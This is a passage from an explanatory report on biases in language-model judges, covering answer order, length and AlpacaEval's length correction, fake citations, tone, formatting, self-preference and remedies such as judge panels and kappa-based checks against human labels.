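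It worked better to have the judges write notes on both summaries first, assess one quality at a time, such as coherence, and have the option to answer "Equal". This cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each quality without the notes or the "Equal" option. But the judges called more than half of the pairs equal in both orders, and they picked the same summary both times in only 8.9% to 29.2% of cases. The study had no human grades, so it can't show whether those ties were right.

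A developer can still use unstable verdicts to decide which questions people should judge. Wang and colleagues sent people the 20% of questions on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most, and the accuracy of the verdicts rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Part of that gain was automatic, because the same people's majority view also defined the correct verdict.

### Order effects when the judge sees one answer

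Order can also matter when a judge grades a single answer, because the prompt still contains lists, such as the score levels. In an experiment described earlier, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rearranged five score levels so that each appeared equally often in every place on the list, which means a judge with no position bias would choose each place about 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while gpt-oss-20b was biased towards the first.

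The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt covers several. The same six judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, from 1 to 5, with the criteria in different orders. A criterion's place on the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between the best and worst places was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B. HealthBench avoids this problem by grading each criterion in a separate request.

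These shifts can change which answer looks best. When the judges graded four answers to the same prompt, averaging over different orders of the score levels, instead of using a fixed order, changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may explain only part of this. With a fixed order, a judge gives nearly the same whole number every time, so several answers can tie for first place. Averaging over different orders breaks those ties. The top answer also changed on 21% to 38% of prompts with gpt-oss-120b, which had almost no position bias in this test.

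Telling the judges to ignore the order of the levels barely reduced the bias, while adding two worked examples cut it by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked better, and using three orders improved agreement with people 70% as much as using ten.

Named verdicts probably carry the same risk. A developer can easily test this by rearranging SimpleQA's three definitions, but the list for the freezer answers needs more care because its verdicts apply in a fixed order. The developer would have to number those verdicts by priority, then reorder the definitions without changing the numbers.

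## AlpacaEval: correcting for the preference for longer answers

Judging two answers in both orders cancels the effect of their position but not of their length. Model judges often choose the longer answer, which may be the right choice because longer answers are often better. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots with one fixed model, length raised scores so much that the developers introduced a correction for it in 2024.

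A reply to the question about the half-full freezer becomes longer and more useful if it explains that the food stays frozen for about 24 hours. Assuring the user that food safety is important only adds length. A judge that rewards both additions has a length bias, but counting how often the longer answer wins doesn't show which of those wins were deserved.

Researchers can hold quality fixed by adding words without content, as in MT-Bench's padded-list test, or they can leave the answers unchanged and estimate how much length contributes to the verdicts. If they have labels for the right choices, subtraction may be enough. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the right choice and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 65% has a length bias of 20 points.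 This measure would miss a bias that the judge shares with the people who wrote the labels.

### How wordy answers climbed the leaderboard

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

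AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the answers but didn't control for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data the developers analysed. AlpacaEval then became a public leaderboard, and model developers could move up the rankings by making their models give longer answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model could gain. They asked models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as they could without omitting necessary information. The table shows each win rate before and after their correction:

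| Model | Brief | Brief, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Wordy | Wordy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

With normal prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was three times Claude 2.1's. But Claude 2.1 scored higher when it was prompted to be wordy and GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to be brief. The correction put GPT-4 Turbo back ahead, though Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by switching from brief to wordy answers. Some of that gain may be deserved, since asking for more detail can also produce more useful content.

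### Setting the length term to zero

The correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction. For tested model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted probability that m wins is

P = logistic(θ(m) − θ(b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x)),

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

The difference θ(m) − θ(b) is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The variable d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. φ sets how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

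A program finds the values that best predict the judge's actual verdicts. To remove the effect of length, it then sets d to 0, as if both answers were equally long. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears:

corrected P = logistic(θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x)).

The average over the 805 instructions is the length-controlled win rate.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 shows the effect. Its answers were on average 44% shorter than the baseline's, and it won 15.8% of the time. The following values are invented to reproduce its results, and they ignore differences between instructions. Suppose θ(m) − θ(b) is −0.84, φ is 1.09, and every answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is then 1.09 × tanh(−1) = −0.83, and the predicted win rate is

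1/(1 + exp(0.84 + 0.83)) = 15.8%.

Without the length term, it is

1/(1 + exp(0.84)) = 30.2%.

This model rose 20 places on the corrected leaderboard. Snorkel AI's version of Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. GPT-4, which had scored less than half as much as Snorkel's model before the correction, now ranked just above it.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters may also favour long answers, but if their preference had been as strong as the model judge's, correcting only AlpacaEval for it should have lowered the correlation.

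### Does the correction remove real quality?

The regression includes the length of an answer but not its content. If a model's longer answers also contain more useful information, they will win more often for that reason. The regression will attribute some of those wins to length, and the correction will remove them.

Hu, Song and colleagues found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects verdicts through the amount of information in an answer, which is often what a user wants. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, acknowledges the same weakness in its own correction for style. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

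Dubois and colleagues assume that a developer wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That suits someone who suspects padding, but less so a tutoring service whose users want full explanations. Reporting both win rates and the average answer length would let readers choose between them.

A correction for length also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones alone. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

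### Fake citations and emotional tone

Other surface features can sway a judge. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges for 12 kinds of bias, including deference to a claimed majority and to the names of famous models. In most tests, a judge compared two answers, then compared them again after the researchers changed one thing.

The study tested the effect of length by having GPT-4 Turbo pad the worse answer with redundant phrases. It tested tone by having the model rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and authority by having it invent a book, a web address or a quotation as a source. It didn't test the effect of a confident tone.

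Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing in the prompt has changed. The table therefore shows the percentage of verdicts that changed after each edit, minus the percentage that changed when the judge saw the original pair again:

| Judge | Padding | Emotional tone | Fake citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.8 | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5 | 33.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 29.9 | 13.8 |
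| GLM-4 | 8.3 | 29.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.7 | 33.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 11.0 | 34.3 | 12.5 |

The subtraction makes a large difference for GPT-4 Turbo, which changed 15.4% of its verdicts after a fake citation and 14.4% without one. Emotional tone had the largest effect on every judge except ChatGPT. The judges generally favored answers less often when they were emotional, and fearful answers least of all.

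The padding test padded only the worse answer, so it could miss a bias against padding. A judge with that bias would keep choosing the better answer and look unbiased. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated nine of the tests, adding padding and citations to each answer in turn. They also fixed two problems in the original data, where the better answer always came first and most citations seemed to belong to other questions.

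These are the percentages of verdicts in favour of the better answer for five of their judges:

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | No citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 59% | 94% | 27% |
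| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 74% | 87% | 35% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with padding or citations, while the 2026 models favoured answers without them. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly chose the answer without a citation, so its accuracy was 94% when the citation was on the worse answer but only 27% when it was on the better one.

Avoiding these citations may be reasonable, since all of them were fake. One had Nelson Mandela commenting on a quiz question about a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges avoid citations too readily.

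The results for tone are also hard to interpret. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the median accuracy of the five 2026 models fell from 97% to 30%. One of the rewritten maths answers begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which a rewrite like this can easily damage. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people judge the rewritten answers, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right.

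### Formatting and the side effects of remedies

Soumik tested five judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. Each formatting pair had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. In each length pair, one version was meant to add words but no facts. Soumik also used 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better, because the shorter one was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.

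The bias scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or Markdown version minus the share for the other version:

| Judge | Preference for longer version | Preference for Markdown | Chose the full answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 88% |
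| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 | 96% |

All five judges usually recognised the complete answer, but three also favoured longer answers when the extra length added nothing. Claude's preference for shorter answers could be chance, since −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs out of 50. In 16 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, so Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length.

The preference for Markdown was larger, but it could reflect a real advantage for readers. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so neither format was clearly better. Still, the model judges' preference was strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing, which is consistent with lists and headings sometimes helping readers.

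Soumik also compared several remedies. The most successful one on MT-Bench had the judge reason step by step, score five criteria and compare the answers in both orders. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. The other two judges showed no clear change.

However, the same remedy moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o's score for length went from −0.04 to 0.28, and Claude's from −0.12 to 0.14. This may be partly because the criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning. Agreement with people could still rise if the MT-Bench voters also liked longer answers.

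The remedy also did badly on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, where Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. Comparing both orders turns conflicting verdicts into ties, and a tie is always wrong on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better there, raising Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. It also reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49.

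### Why recent studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 2026, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used one prompt and one measure on MT-Bench and warn against generalising. When Zarei and colleagues compared summaries of Guardian articles, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, though winning summaries averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losing ones.

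Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until a word counter showed they were close to a tenth of the article's length. Asking for that length hadn't worked well, since only 7% to 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. After the rewriting, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, and the average length gap between winner and loser was about one word. The study had no human grades, so it can't show how much of the original 74% was bias and how much was useful extra content.

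The choice of judges doesn't explain the disagreement, because Norman and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which clearly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the four judges of the Guardian summaries.

The answers being compared are a more likely explanation. Many of MT-Bench's comparisons are easy, so the difference in quality often decides the verdict. The Guardian summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other, and Soumik's pairs were meant to contain the same facts, so length could influence the verdict more. A result near zero can also average out opposite effects, for example if a judge rewards useful detail and rejects padding.

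The prompt may matter too. Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, while Soumik's basic prompt only asked for a verdict with reasons. But that instruction isn't enough by itself, since GPT-3.5 still favoured padded answers when given it on MT-Bench and in the 2026 test.

A developer can check how a judge treats padding by adding it to the worse answer in each of a set of labelled pairs, then to the better answer instead. If the judge's accuracy falls when the worse answer is padded, it rewards padding. If accuracy falls when the better answer is padded, the judge penalises padding, and a model that gives thorough answers may score too low.

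## Do models favour their own answers?

Most evaluations hide which model wrote an answer, but a judge can still favour its own answers because they share its style and mistakes. In most of the recent experiments, at least some judges do this, though early studies overstated the effect.

When GPT-4 picks its own answer over a weaker model's, it may be right, since stronger models usually write better answers. If people find the two answers equally good and GPT-4 still picks its own most of the time, it has a self-preference. If its verdict changes only when the prompt names an author, it is reacting to the label, which may be false. Hiding the names rules out that reaction, but only an experiment that controls for answer quality can distinguish self-preference from good judgment. The own-answer win rates in the 2023 MT-Bench study don't distinguish the two.

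### Recognising its own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person. They asked in one prompt which summary was better, and in a separate prompt which one the model had written. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave its own summary.

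GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. All three models showed signs of preferring their own summaries. If two models agreed about which of their summaries were better, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 1. The totals were above 1, so both models must have favoured their own summaries on some articles.

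The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, which raised their accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with accuracy. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same linear relationship.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes self-preference. The extra training also made the models more confident in their choices overall, which could push both scores away from 0.5 together. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence as initial, and they had no human ratings to show which summaries were better.

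### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable. They first measured the bias of eight judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena:

bias = (agreement with people when people preferred the judge's answer) − (agreement when people preferred the other answer).

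GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.4% of the votes against them. Its bias of 0.520 was the highest of the eight models.

As with the MT-Bench win rates, voters' mistakes can make a good judge look biased. Suppose GPT-4's answers are better in 90% of comparisons, and people pick the wrong answer one time in ten. People would then vote against GPT-4 by mistake in 9% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.1) and correctly in another 9% (0.1 × 0.9), so half of the votes against it would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with 98.8% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, and the difference would give it a "bias" of 0.49.

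To test their explanation, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. Models usually give their own text a low perplexity. Most of the judges tested chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. For four of the six judges in the main test, it made little difference whether the predictable answer was the judge's own. That suggests that authorship matters mainly because a model's own text is predictable to it.

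The researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, strongly preferred predictable text but underrated its own answers, which the theory doesn't explain. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found that perplexity correlated with a judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation.

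### Self-preference or a failure to spot the mistake?

When a task has a checkable answer, researchers can see whether a judge was right to choose its own. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven judges on maths, programming and multiple-choice questions. They looked at pairs of answers, one from the judge and one from another model, in which only one was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own maths answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one in a pair.

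The 86% may overstate self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, its mistake doesn't come from favouring itself.

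The table shows some of their results. For summaries and general instructions, other models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge | Task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from choosing another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 67.6% | +17.1 points |
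| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Maths | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies. Across all their tests, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' errors and leave 10.4% unexplained. Individual judges differed widely from that average, and some still favoured their own wrong answers by about 20 points.

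In a repeat of the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries, so its original preference may have had little to do with authorship. However, two summaries that are both judged worse than a third aren't necessarily equally bad.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by the research group Epoch AI (November 2026), reports that recent models preferred their own output to better human work on research tasks. The models may have favoured their own work, or they may have failed to recognise that the human work was better. Replacing the model's output with similar work by another model would help to show which explanation is right.

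### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for quality on open-ended questions by selecting equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

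Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had the same model compare equally good answers by two other models and counted how often it chose a designated one both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates:

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference |
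|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the twenty models clearly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat had the largest self-preference even though it chose the better answer in 87% of easy comparisons, the highest rate of the twenty. Seven models chose the better answer in less than 80% of these comparisons, and four of those did little better than guessing, so the self-preference scores of all seven are hard to interpret.

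The answers may have been less equal than the method assumes. The scores GPT-5 and Gemini gave the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. On deliberately difficult cases, three experts' groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs.

The baseline also does less than Yang and colleagues say, because it corrects only for verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Yang and colleagues argue that it removes general preferences, such as favouring long answers, but if a judge favours long answers and also writes them, that preference still counts as self-preference.

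### Comparing judges on the same answer

Another way to control for quality is to have several judges assess the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers from 1 (best) to 8. For each answer,

rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

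If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. A strong answer doesn't raise this number by itself, because all the judges rank the same text.

All eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, favoured their own answers, with an average bias of 1.22 places. In simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

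The 1.22 slightly overstates how far each judge moves its own answer. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, the other seven move down by an average of 1/7 of a place. If every judge moves its own answer up x places, the measured bias is x + x/7, so x is about 1.07.

These results don't show that judges recognise their own writing. A model that tends to recommend a particular drug may also rank answers recommending that drug higher, whoever wrote them. In a single case, the model that wrote an answer could be right about it and the other judges wrong, but that can't be true of all eight models at once.

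Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report a much larger effect. Four models made 8,000 blind comparisons between definitions from five English dictionaries and definitions written by the same four models. The most extreme judge showed a self-preference of 73.3 percentage points.

Blind comparison rules out a reaction to names but doesn't control for quality. The design makes it possible to do so, because all four judges assessed the same sources. If the 73.3 points measure how much more a judge supports its own definitions than the other judges support them, most of the effect is probably bias or a difference in taste. If they measure how much more a judge supports its own definitions than those from other sources, a model that writes better definitions would also look biased. The figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of bias alone.

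### Favour towards related models

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They studied four families of open models, where a family is a group of related models from one developer. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative and of models from the other families. Each pair of answers shared one point, and the table shows the average share that went to each family:

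| Family | Share from its own family's judge | That judge's average share for other families | Average share from the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first column with the last keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. By that measure, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from their own family's judge, Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama 3.4. Comparing the first two columns makes Qwen's judge look biased by 16.0 points and Yi's look fair, but those differences also reflect answer quality, since Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

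Judges reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The researchers counted these pairs as ties, which may have hidden some further preference among judges for models from their own family.

Predictability seems to explain part of the effect. The judges gave related models' text an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability caused part of the effect, because related models share other traits.

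Only some judges favour answers from their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges and found no consistent advantage for either family. On one measure, the GPT judge gave GPT's descriptions 0.48, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58.

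Some evidence of family preference comes from comparisons that don't control for quality. *League of LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI judges gave OpenAI answers an average of 79.94 and other answers 70.94, but acknowledges that the OpenAI answers may have been better. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam answers leniently, but it may be lenient towards every model.

### Favouritism on yes-or-no criteria

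A judge should have less room for favouritism when it only has to decide whether an answer meets each of a set of specific criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or passing a particular software test. They calculated how often a judge passed an answer that had failed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

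On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. Most judges had a clear self-preference on the programming tests. GPT-5's ratio there was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge that makes few mistakes can have a very high ratio if most of those mistakes involve its own answers. Part of GPT-5's ratio may come from bugs that it misses both when writing code and when checking it.

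On HealthBench, the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points, and self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points. The true effect may be larger because the five judges included relatives of the tested models. Self-preference affected criteria for bad content more than criteria for good content, and criteria about communication or emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. A developer who uses a long list of criteria therefore still has to consider which model applies it.

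In the tests with checkable instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria. Seeing both answers together may make it easier for a model to identify its own.

### When the prompt names an author

Naming an author can change a model's verdict on a text even when the text stays the same. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, an article from the University of Zurich, describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale. Four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral wrote statements on 24 controversial topics, such as compulsory vaccination. The same models then produced 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with the statements. Some prompts gave no author, while others attributed the text to a person of a certain nationality or to another model.

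The four models' ratings agreed with each other more than 90% of the time when the prompt named no author, and substantially less often when it named one. All four models, including DeepSeek's, agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75% on some geopolitical topics, such as Taiwan's sovereignty.

Most of the models also agreed slightly less with text attributed to another AI than with text attributed to a person. This differs from self-preference, which favours a model's own text and can occur without any attribution. The experiment measured agreement with an opinion, so the effect on grades for factual answers could be smaller.

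Labels have had mixed effects in other experiments. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the authors' names on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own in one collection of articles but not in the other. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports effects in both directions. Hiding the names is an easy precaution, but the medical results show that it leaves most self-preference in place.

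### Changing the judge or the prompt

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a family that isn't being tested. This removes direct favouritism, but a developer comparing models from all the leading companies may have no strong unrelated judge left. A weaker judge can introduce more errors than it prevents. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at judging them, with correlations between the two accuracies ranging from 0.71 to 0.90. Models from different companies can also resemble each other if one was trained on another's output.

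Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. Yang and colleagues had judges decide which answer was better on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and picked the answer that won on most of them. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across four models that had favoured their own answers. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged a reduction of less than 20%.

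The evidence on having judges reason first is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for judges' errors, found inconsistent results, and self-preference increased for some Qwen models.

### Combining several judges

A mixed panel dilutes each judge's bias. If four judges from different companies each add 8 points to the win rate of their own company's model, averaging their verdicts reduces each model's gain to 2 points. A fifth company's model gains nothing, which puts it at a 2-point disadvantage. That could change its rank, since Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of only 1.09 points between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten. In their own experiment, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the results compared with a panel balanced by model family.

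Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The benefit came mainly from including accurate judges, and less from using different families.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use a statistical adjustment instead. They start with Elo, a rating system from chess in which a model gains more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. A small neural network then adjusts the result of each comparison and how much it counts, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. They train the network to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges, without using human labels.

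The researchers then tested the method on 100 new prompts with human ratings:

| Method | Average spread between judges, in Elo points | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, ordinary Elo | 194 | 0.651 |
| One judge, adjusted | 71 | 0.812 |
| One judge, adjusted without using its own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten judges | – | 0.89 |

The first three correlations are averages over the ten judges. The adjustment raised the correlation by 0.161, or about 25%, but averaging all ten judges worked better. The adjustment is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford to run ten judges every time. When the adjustment was made without the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more with each other but much less with people. Closer agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that their bias is gone.

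Neither a panel nor this adjustment can remove a bias that most of the judges share, and the adjustment may strengthen it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people rated how wordy a model's answers were. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the text, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the panel more consistent, but a developer would need human ratings to discover the error.

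## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its counts

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still miss most of the bad ones. Measuring the judge's errors on good and bad answers separately exposes this problem. It also lets the developer estimate the true pass rate from the judge's counts, though sometimes only very roughly.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people and a judge both label 100 answers:

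| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Judge: incorrect | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good, but a judge that called every answer correct would agree with people on 80. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that the judge would reach by handing out its 88 "correct" and 12 "incorrect" labels at random:

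kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

By chance, both would choose "correct" for 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4% of answers and "incorrect" for 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4%, so chance agreement is 72.8%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728) = 0.41. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the judge that calls everything correct has a kappa of 0.

Norman and colleagues calculated kappa for 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 human verdicts from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They also measured position bias and test-retest reliability, for a total of about 541,000 judgments. The table shows six of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets:

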